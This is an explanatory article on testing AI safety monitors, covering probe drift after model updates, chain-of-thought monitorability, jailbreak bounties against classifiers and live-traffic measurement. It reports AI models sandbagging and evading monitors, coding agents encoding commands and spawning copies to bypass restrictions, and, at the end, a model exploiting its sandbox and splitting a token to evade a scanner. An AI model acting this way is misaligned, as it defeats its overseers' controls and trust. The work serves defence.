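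| Target of the probe | Change in AUROC | Change in detection rate at 1% false positives | Share of cases with an AUROC drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes requests | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

Detection fell most for the high-stakes probe, although its AUROC barely changed, so checking AUROC alone would miss the drop. The detection figures are rough because each test had at most about 150 harmless cases, and a 1% false-positive rate depends on one or two of them.

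Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the models still represented the information, but in a slightly different direction. Duan therefore tried a repair that needs no labels. An operator runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, learns a mapping between the two sets of activations, and uses it to translate the new activations for the old probe. This repaired all 111 stale cases Duan tried it on.

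The standard for a repair was lenient, however. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) counts a repair as successful if it recovers half of the lost AUROC or brings it back above 0.70. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.71 would therefore pass, though many operators would reject it.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence that fine-tuning degrades probes more than quantization does. On a 3-billion-parameter model, small amounts of fine-tuning on refusals lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by roughly 8 to 10 points, while quantization alone had no comparable effect. The paper proposes "anchored" probes, which describe an activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts. These probes removed nearly all of the small loss from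 quantization but only part of the loss from fine-tuning.

### A threshold can fail while the ranking survives

Shire and Kim froze the threshold as well as the probe. They set each threshold for 1% false positives on one version of a public model and measured the false positive rate on a later version. In the first group of nine comparisons, the rate at least doubled in eight. In the second group of nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The groups differ in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the results can't show which difference made the second group more stable.

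In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, and Duan's criteria would have classed every probe as healthy.

This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A threshold *T* for 1% false positives is then 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update changes the mean to μ′ and the standard deviation to σ′, the new false positive rate is

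$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu'}{\sigma'}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If every score rises by one standard deviation, the false positive rate goes from 1% to 9%. The harmful scores rise by the same amount, so the order and the AUROC don't change at all.

Shire and Kim found that the mean and spread of the harmless scores explain most of the observed change. Predictions from these two numbers were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 preregistered cases. Little changed in many of those cases, and the share was 77.3% among the 22 in which the rate changed noticeably.

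Operators can use the same two numbers, the mean and spread of the scores, for a quick check that needs no new labels. They run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and estimate the false positive rate from the scores. In the first group of updates, this check flagged 91.8% of the damaged cases, those in which the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A check on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the damaged cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Leong used to detect changes in traffic, flagged more of the damaged cases than the first check did but cleared only 54.3% of the undamaged ones, because it reacts to any change in the distribution, including changes too far from the threshold to affect the false positive rate.

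The repair is also simple. Resetting the threshold on stored or fresh harmless prompts returned Shire and Kim's average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. When they translated the activations with one common way of learning the mapping but kept the old threshold, the false positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every group of results they tested. An operator who uses Duan's repair therefore still has to set a new threshold.

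A new threshold restores only the false positive rate. If the update has weakened the signal, the monitor will detect fewer harmful prompts at the same false positive rate, and the operator needs labelled harmful prompts to find out. Developers who own both the model and the probe can also retrain the probe for each release. Shire and Kim acknowledge that their study assumes the model changes while the probe and threshold stay fixed. This assumption is most plausible for a company that runs its own probe on someone else's model.

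### Measuring how readable a model's reasoning is

Some monitors read a model's chain of thought rather than directions in its activations, but training can also change what the model writes. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tracks this. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specific property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since clear reasoning in French doesn't help a monitor that can't read French.

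Their score, called g-mean², multiplies the detection rate *d* by the share of negative cases that raise no alarm:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=d\,(1-f)$$

A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that always or never raises an alarm scores 0. Accuracy would be misleading because models differ in how often they misbehave. If a model cheats in 1% of its runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

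To calculate the score, the researchers have to know what the model really did. They use three kinds of test:

- Some tasks reveal the behaviour directly. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the checks, the model must have cheated.
- Some mathematics and physics problems have only a few known solutions. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of those solutions in its reasoning. These tests measure only the detection rate.
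- In the remaining tests, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.

The hint tests need a correction because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer without using the hint. Suppose a model guesses among four options when there is no hint, choosing the hinted option 25% of the time, and chooses it 85% of the time when the hint is present. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%, and a monitor gets a full score for detection if it flags at least 71% of them. This threshold is lenient. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and guessed otherwise, the hint caused 94% of those answers, and a monitor with a full score could have missed a quarter of the answers the hint caused.

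The score is better for comparing models than for deciding whether a monitor is ready to deploy. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful cases with a 10% false alarm rate scores 0.81, while one that detects 70% with a 0.1% false alarm rate scores 0.70. When harmful cases are rare, most operators would prefer the second. Guan and colleagues did not calibrate their monitors to a false positive rate on live traffic.

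### What training does to written reasoning

Monitorability rose at first and then stayed fairly steady in the two large training runs that Guan and colleagues examined, for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, apart from a dip in the middle of the second run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could still make reasoning less informative by favouring shorter reasoning or teaching the model to leave out whatever tends to accompany a bad grade.

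They also deliberately tried to make reasoning less readable. When they rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its reasoning became much shorter and monitorability fell sharply. Later in training, some of the reasoning consisted of a single filler word, such as "Weasel". In another run, they penalised the model for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on tests. Only one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline, so a company that relied on a few evaluations could easily have missed it.

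OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor. This requires more computation and involves a small loss of capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Monitoring also improved when OpenAI asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and read the reasoning behind its reply, especially when the original reasoning was short.

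In a test of deliberate underperformance, an apparent decline in monitorability late in the o3 training run turned out to be noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the model had largely stopped underperforming, so the monitor had nothing to detect. When 30 samples with a prompt change are compared with 30 without it, a change that has no effect will seem to have one about half the time. OpenAI now uses 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and calculates the score from the rest. Under this rule, there was too little data to report a score for the later part of the run.

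OpenAI also promised to publish monitorability results with its future reasoning models. For its September 2026 release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a drop in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When told to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

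Shorter reasoning probably does not fully explain the drop in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the safety report published with the model, as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths".

OpenAI separately tests controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI points out that if a model can do this when it knows someone is watching, evaluations may overestimate how well monitoring works. The news site Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model was even better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

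These evasion results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The evasion results still weaken any argument that a model is safe because a monitor found nothing in its reasoning, since they show that the model can hide some things when it tries.

Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline with additional training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), such training raised the detection rate on MBPP, a set of programming problems, from 1.4% to 37.4%. The monitor still missed more than 60% of cases, and the gains on several other benchmarks were small.

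### Changes that should trigger a retest

An operator should test a monitor again when any of these things happen:

- The developer fine-tunes the model or releases a new version. The operator should set a probe's threshold again on harmless prompts and measure detection on labelled harmful ones.
- The developer quantizes the model. A count of false alarms on stored harmless prompts is a reasonable first check, since quantization alone has done little damage so far.
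- The service starts to accept longer inputs or longer conversations. The test needs harmless examples as well as attacks, because a probe that finds every long attack may also flag most long documents.
- The service reaches users who write in another language or style, or who bring new kinds of tasks.
- The operator wants the monitor to cover a new type of harm or deception.
- The operator changes the monitor itself, including its prompt, the way it combines token scores, or the range of cases that it passes to a second monitor.
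- The developer lowers the model's reasoning effort, penalises long reasoning, or starts to reward or punish what the model writes in its chain of thought.
- A new model turns out to be better at controlling its written reasoning.
- The distribution of scores or the number of alarms changes and nobody knows why.
- Red-teamers or users find a new way past the monitor.

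## Red-teaming deployed safeguards

New writing styles and model updates can defeat a monitor by accident, but attackers deliberately try one prompt after another until something works. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore treats robustness to attack as a separate property. Two systems can perform equally well on plain harmful requests and still differ substantially in how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards.

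One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail. To measure how hard the safeguard is to defeat, a developer has to set the attackers' access, time and pay, the questions they must get answered, the grading rule, and the definition of a serious failure. Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers++, the system behind the cascade described at the start, show how much the results depend on these choices.

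### Four versions of Anthropic's defence

A constitutional classifier is a model that Anthropic trains to recognise forbidden content. Anthropic generates the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed, so it can cover a new threat by changing the list and generating more examples.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested four systems, all designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

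- The old system used one classifier for the request and a smaller one for the answer.
- Its replacement, the exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. It needed 50% more compute than the old system.
- In the two-stage version, a smaller exchange classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. This cut compute to 28% of the old system's.
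- The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which cut compute much further.

The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph. To avoid this, the researchers average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and give each position *t* in the text a weight in training:

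$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

Here *z*ₜ is the averaged score at position *t*, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, the value they used, averaged scores of −2, −1 and 3 give the third position 98% of the weight, so the harmless opening hardly counts. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer also gets a large weight, which makes sense when one alarm can cut off the rest of the answer.

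The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, only slightly more than a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 missed. Stored attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so Anthropic also paid people to attack the complete systems.

### How Anthropic counted failures

Participants attacked the guarded model through Anthropic's API. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight questions about weapons. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign.

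Language models graded the answers using a checklist for each question, which they drew up from the answer of a model without safeguards. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer it produced scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

Suppose the unguarded model scores 20 points on every question. An attack that gets 10 points on each of six questions counts as a serious failure, but one that gets all 20 points on only five questions does not, although someone with a particular weapon in mind might well prefer the second attack.

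Disagreement over which jailbreaks are serious can have large consequences. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's reply, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A test that counts only universal jailbreaks would miss such a case.

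The comparison with an unguarded model is useful because an attack can also make the model less capable. Two attacks of a kind that got past the old system cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. Other attacks barely reduce capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak tested with blocking switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark was 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

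*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated graders with human judgements on two data sets and found that the choice of grader is an important source of variation in results. Anthropic used the same grading method throughout, so this mainly affects comparisons of its counts with another company's.

### Confidence intervals for small counts

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | 95% interval | Universal jailbreaks |
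|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0 |

The last column counts attacks that succeeded on all eight questions.

These intervals assume that every query has the same tiny chance of producing a serious failure, independently of the others. The number of failures *X* then follows a Poisson distribution. If testers found *k* failures, the lower and upper limits on the expected number satisfy

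$$\Pr(X\ge k\mid\lambda_{\text{low}})=0.025,\qquad \Pr(X\le k\mid\lambda_{\text{high}})=0.025$$

For two failures, the limits are 0.24 and 7.2. Dividing them by 0.226 million queries gives the exchange classifier's interval of 1.1 to 32.0 per million.

The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half the old system's, but this comparison alone is weak evidence that it is more robust. Its interval covers practically the whole of the old system's interval. A direct test leads to the same conclusion. The two systems had 15 failures between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both were equally robust, each failure would have had a 24.5% chance of occurring on the exchange classifier, and the probability of two or fewer would be

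$$\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{15}{j}\,0.245^{\,j}\,0.755^{\,15-j}\approx 0.25$$

Chance alone would produce a result this favourable about one time in four. The old system's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from half to 19 times the new system's.

More queries against the old system would hardly have reduced the uncertainty in the comparison. When comparing rare events, OpenAI approximates the variance of the logarithm of the ratio of two rates as 1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two counts. For 13 and 2 failures, this is 0.08 + 0.50, so most of the variance comes from the smaller count. Anthropic would have needed roughly 2.3 million queries against each system for an 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size.

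The later tests strengthen the case for the newer designs. The three newer systems had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the old one, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. Pooling can't show which of the three is best. The final system had the lowest failure rate, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. But if it were only as robust as the two-stage version, there would still be a 51% chance that it had at most one of the two systems' six combined failures.

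The true uncertainty is probably larger than these calculations suggest. If one skilled tester found several of the 13 failures, for example, they aren't independent. Anthropic also changed the test along the way:

- It replaced four of the eight questions before testing the two-stage version and gave participants the old ones, with their checklists, for practice. This probably made attacks more effective.
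- It stopped charging queries against participants' credits. People may have sent more casual queries as a result, which would lower the failure rate without any improvement in the defence.
- It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions, so participants had less reason to submit an attack that worked on only six.
- The old system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers argue that the first of these changes mattered little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

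Even the number of queries depends partly on the defence. Anthropic counted queries only from participants whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else. A stricter classifier would put more participants above 5%, so more queries would be counted.

### Time to discovery

The time testers need to find an attack is a second measure of robustness. The four universal jailbreaks against the old system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The serious failures of the two-stage version took an average of 33 hours to find, and the final system's only serious failure took 30 hours. The old system's average covers only universal jailbreaks, so it is not directly comparable with the two-stage version's. The testers also reported the times themselves and had an incentive to overstate them,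 because a longer search would sound more impressive.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four. But the minimum depends heavily on how many failures testers find. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the quickest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average, while a single discovery would take 30. A system can therefore have the longest minimum simply because testers broke it only once. The researchers acknowledge that such measures are more sensitive to the amount of testing than the failure rate is, and they use the rate as their main measure.

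An average over successful attacks also leaves out testers who gave up. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure, so the effort per discovery was far more than 30 hours. With only one failure, the 95% interval is wide, from one failure per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) includes unsuccessful attempts by treating the first jailbreak as an event that may never happen. Let *S* be the number of the first attack strategy that works on a harmful request, or infinity if none does. The discovery curve is then

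$$D(s)=\Pr(S\le s)$$

The paper summarises this curve by the area under it, so that early discoveries count for more. Suppose testers try ten strategies on each of two systems and get answers to 60% of harmful requests on both. If the first strategy gets all those answers on one system, but none come until the tenth on the other, adding up the ten values of *D* gives 6 for the first system and 0.6 for the second. The final success rate alone would not show this difference. Anthropic could draw a similar curve with hours in place of strategies if it also recorded the time unsuccessful testers spent.

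### A clean result from limited effort

Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in 569,000 queries. In a footnote, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result was therefore a poor guide to what more skilled attackers could do.

The same caution applies to the final system, for which testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours. At 95% confidence, the true rate for testers like these could be as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. This limit accounts only for chance, not for attackers with more skill or better tools. For a popular service, 1,736 hours is also not much effort, since that many hostile users could match it in an hour.

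A test can also miss failures outside the classifier. During development and red-teaming, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, so it recommends testing the system end to end.

Outside testers at the safety organisation FAR.AI have tried to express the remaining uncertainty as a cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies with 1,000 random combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations put together by experts. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse. Anthropic defines the term differently, so the counts of universal jailbreaks are not comparable.

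| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower limit only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower limit only |

For Grok 4.5, expert guidance raised the share of combinations that worked from 6% to 77%. Timm and colleagues couldn't break two other models. For these, they report the minimum an attacker using their method would probably have to spend, and they state that the result does not guarantee security.

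No jailbreak worked in 1,000 random trials, but the 95% interval for the share of technique combinations that work extends to about 0.38%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample was representative, hundreds of thousands of working combinations could remain undiscovered.

Timm and colleagues also left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack to the target's responses. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had much more success against GPT-5.6 with live feedback from its safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks allowed long tasks such as developing exploits and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before the July 2026 launch, and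 Timm and colleagues tested the model afterwards, so the two results are compatible. But UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

UK AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that checks for misuse, and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. In an earlier test of biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave the institute models with some guardrails removed and switched off selected protections so that testers could attack parts of the safeguards separately. Ordinary attackers lack this access, so they would probably need longer. Privileged access is better for finding weaknesses, but a developer also needs testers with ordinary accounts to estimate how much effort an attack takes in practice.

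Testers with privileged access can still miss jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked them. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI still considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any deep-learning model.

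The same system card shows how stored attacks can exaggerate progress. Without its monitors, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of a set of high-risk biology attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. But OpenAI had generated these attacks to defeat its earlier models. A fairer comparison would give attackers the same time to adapt to each model.

### Adaptive attackers and the value of delay

There is strong evidence that skilled, adaptive attackers can defeat current monitors. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports universal jailbreaks for every system the institute tested. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, since the institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its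 resistance to attack. The clean result for GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a counterexample, but OpenAI doesn't treat it as one.

Defenders of monitoring reply that a safeguard can reduce harm without being unbreakable. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known jailbreak to get past the first model's protection against biological misuse. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. But such protection can be narrow. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that getting past safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

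Delay gives an operator more chances to respond. An attacker who spends hours on failed attempts triggers many alarms, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the account. Developers can also fix the jailbreaks they find. One of OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6 solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. UK AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but malicious users can't yet easily exploit it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

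The strength of this reply depends on who is attacking. Seven hours of expert work may stop someone acting on impulse, but it is little for a group prepared to spend months building a weapon. Attackers can also share jailbreaks. If 100 people use one that took seven hours to develop, that is about four minutes of work per person. Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. Timm and colleagues found that the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models, so a well-defended model offers the most protection when it can do something dangerous that less protected models can't.

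Claims about delay also depend on how well the test attacker chooses its attacks. A November 2026 case study from UK AISI found that the choice of attack policy, the strategy a test attacker follows, can make a monitor's evaluation misleading. An operator who relies on delay should therefore report the time for the fastest attack any tester found, along with that tester's access and tools.

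## Measurements from live traffic

Operators can use live traffic to measure things that an attack test can't, such as how many alarms ordinary use produces. However, they rarely know which live requests are harmful, unlike red-teamers, who know which of their own requests are attacks.

### What an operator can count

An operator can measure five things directly:

- The alarm rate is the share of exchanges or sessions that raise an alarm.
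- The review load is the number of alarms multiplied by the time each one takes to check.
- The cost is the extra compute the monitor uses.
- Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the monitor sees.
- The delay is the time from an action to the alarm, and from the alarm to a response.

None of these is a detection rate. Suppose a monitor raises 500 alarms in a million exchanges, and reviewers who read all 500 decide that 40 were harmful:

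| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| No alarm | ? | ? | 999,500 |

With *T* for the true alarms and *M* for the missed cases, the detection rate is

$$d=\frac{T}{T+M}$$

Suppose a monitor raises 500 alarms in a million exchanges, and 40 of them are correct. It detected 80% of the harmful exchanges if it missed 10, but only 10% if it missed 360. The operator sees the same 500 alarms in both cases and can't tell which is true, because nobody has labelled the other 999,500 exchanges. A fall in the alarm rate is also ambiguous, since attackers may have given up or found a way past the monitor.

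The false positive rate is much easier to estimate. It is 460 divided by the number of harmless exchanges, and that number is close to a million whether the monitor missed 10 harmful exchanges or 10,000.

### Anthropic's month of shadow deployment

In Anthropic's shadow deployment of December 2025, described earlier, the probe sent 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to a text classifier, and the whole cascade flagged 0.05%. The classifier therefore cleared about 99% of the cases it received. The probe flagged too much traffic to be usable for refusals on its own, but it worked well as a filter.

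The cascade needed 3.5% of the compute of Anthropic's previous classifiers. If those added about 23.7% to running costs, as Anthropic's early ones did, the new cascade adds about 0.8%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that their final system, which uses a probe, refused 0.050% of production traffic, compared with 0.036% for the version with two text classifiers. Both rates are far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first constitutional classifiers. Differences in traffic could explain the small gap between the two newer systems.

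The researchers found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did, so scientists may get far more of these refusals than other users. If scientific questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused one scientific question in 20. The text classifier in the second stage probably removes many of the probe's false alarms, but an operator would have to measure the refusal rate for scientists separately to confirm this.

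A shadow deployment also can't show how people react to the monitor. Nobody gets a refusal, so legitimate users don't rephrase their questions and attackers don't look for ways around the monitor. Once the operator switched it on, both reactions would change the traffic and therefore the alarm rate.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes how OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents often have access to the company's software and computers. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, read each session in full, including the agent's tool calls and chain of thought. Other monitors, some of them older models, read the same sessions. The system sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Among other things, OpenAI found agents that had encoded their commands to get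 past monitors and agents that had called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions.

The trade publication IT Brief UK reports the main results:

- The system ran for five months and covered tens of millions of coding sessions.
- About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them because of deliberate red-teaming by OpenAI.
- No real conversation raised an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals.
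- The monitor flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, and also found others.

OpenAI also put the share of internal coding traffic outside the monitor's coverage at less than 0.1%.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions. The rate of real misbehaviour at this level could be lower because of the red-teaming, or higher because of missed cases.

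The absence of alerts at the highest level is reassuring only if the monitor would probably have detected such a case. If it detects each one independently with probability *d*, the chance that it misses all of *k* cases is

$$(1-d)^k$$

For a monitor that detects half of such cases, this chance falls below 5% once there are five cases, so five months without a detection would be good evidence that there were fewer than five. For a monitor that detects 10%, the same record is compatible with up to 28 cases, and for one that detects 1%, with up to 298. An operator can't determine from live traffic which of these detection rates its monitor has.

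### What the employee reports prove

The result on employee reports is more informative because employees noticed these problems without the monitor's help. Even one reported incident that the monitor had not flagged would have revealed a gap, and OpenAI found no such incidents. The monitor also found incidents that no employee had reported, so it was better than relying on staff to notice problems.

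How much further the result goes depends first on the number of reports. If employees reported a random sample of *n* incidents and the monitor flagged all of them, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate would be

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

That is 74% for 10 reports and 95% for 59.

However, employees don't report a random sample. They notice an agent that deletes their files, but they may well overlook one that slightly changes a test result. The deletion is probably also easier for a monitor to detect.

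Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. In the simplest version of their method, known as capture–recapture, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers caught in each round and *m* is the number caught in both. If the monitor is one round and employee reports are the other, *m* equals *n*₂ because every employee report is also a monitor alert. The estimated total is then the number of real incidents the monitor found, which implies that it missed none.

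Capture–recapture assumes that the monitor is no more likely to detect incidents that employees notice than other incidents. Suppose there are 200 obvious incidents and 800 subtle ones. The monitor detects all the obvious ones and a tenth of the subtle ones, 280 in total. Employees report 20 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. Because the monitor flagged all 20 reported incidents, capture–recapture estimates that there were 280 incidents. The true total is 1,000, and the monitor detected only 28% of them.

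This example is deliberately extreme, but the error almost certainly goes in this direction. OpenAI's result is compatible with a high detection rate for conspicuous incidents and a low one for subtle incidents, which matter more for scheming because a scheming model would try not to be noticed.

### Planted cases and random review

An operator can estimate how many harmful cases it misses by planting known ones in live traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic already test their internal monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. Planting these among real cases without telling the reviewers tests the whole response process, not just the monitor. Suppose the operator plants 100 cases. The monitor flags 90, a later filter passes on 63 of these, and reviewers recognise 50 as serious. The monitor's detection rate is 90%, but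 the whole system's is 50%.

Planted cases give a detection rate only for the kinds of harm someone thought to plant. They may also be easier to detect than real ones, because people or models wrote them to contain a clear violation. Using varied and difficult cases makes the estimate more useful, but they still aren't a random sample of future misbehaviour.

Randomly reviewing traffic that raised no alarm can find failures that nobody imagined, but it takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 random exchanges out of 10 million and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful exchanges is about 0.1%, which still allows 10,000 missed cases. To show that there were fewer than 10, they would have to read roughly 2.5 million exchanges.

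Reviewers can save effort by reading more of the cases that scored just below the threshold. To correct for this, they give each harmful case they find a weight of one divided by its chance of selection:

$$\hat M=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{p_i}$$

The sum runs over the harmful cases the reviewers found, and *pᵢ* is the probability that they would select case *i*. Suppose 100,000 exchanges fall just below the threshold and 9.9 million score much lower. Reviewers read 10,000 of the first group and find 12 harmful ones. Each represents ten harmful exchanges, so the estimate for that group is 120 missed cases.

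They also read 1,000 of the low-scoring exchanges and find nothing. The estimate for that group is zero, but its upper limit is about 30,000. Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore in the traffic that the monitor scored as safest, which is where a successfully disguised attack would be. In a cascade like Anthropic's, reviewers could similarly learn a lot from the 5.45% of traffic that the probe passed to the classifier and the classifier cleared, but nothing about harmful requests that the probe missed.

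Random review works much better for common problems. If agents exceed their instructions in 1% of sessions without an alarm, reviewers who read 500 of those sessions will find about five examples. The operator can then estimate the rate and use the examples to improve the monitor. This assumes that the reviewers can recognise the problem, which gets harder as sessions get longer.

### Replaying known failures

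Internal use can also reveal failures that developers then turn into tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one task for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not detected. It was asked to post an experiment's results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. Another time, when a scanner blocked an access token the model was trying to use, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so that the scanner could not detect the whole token.

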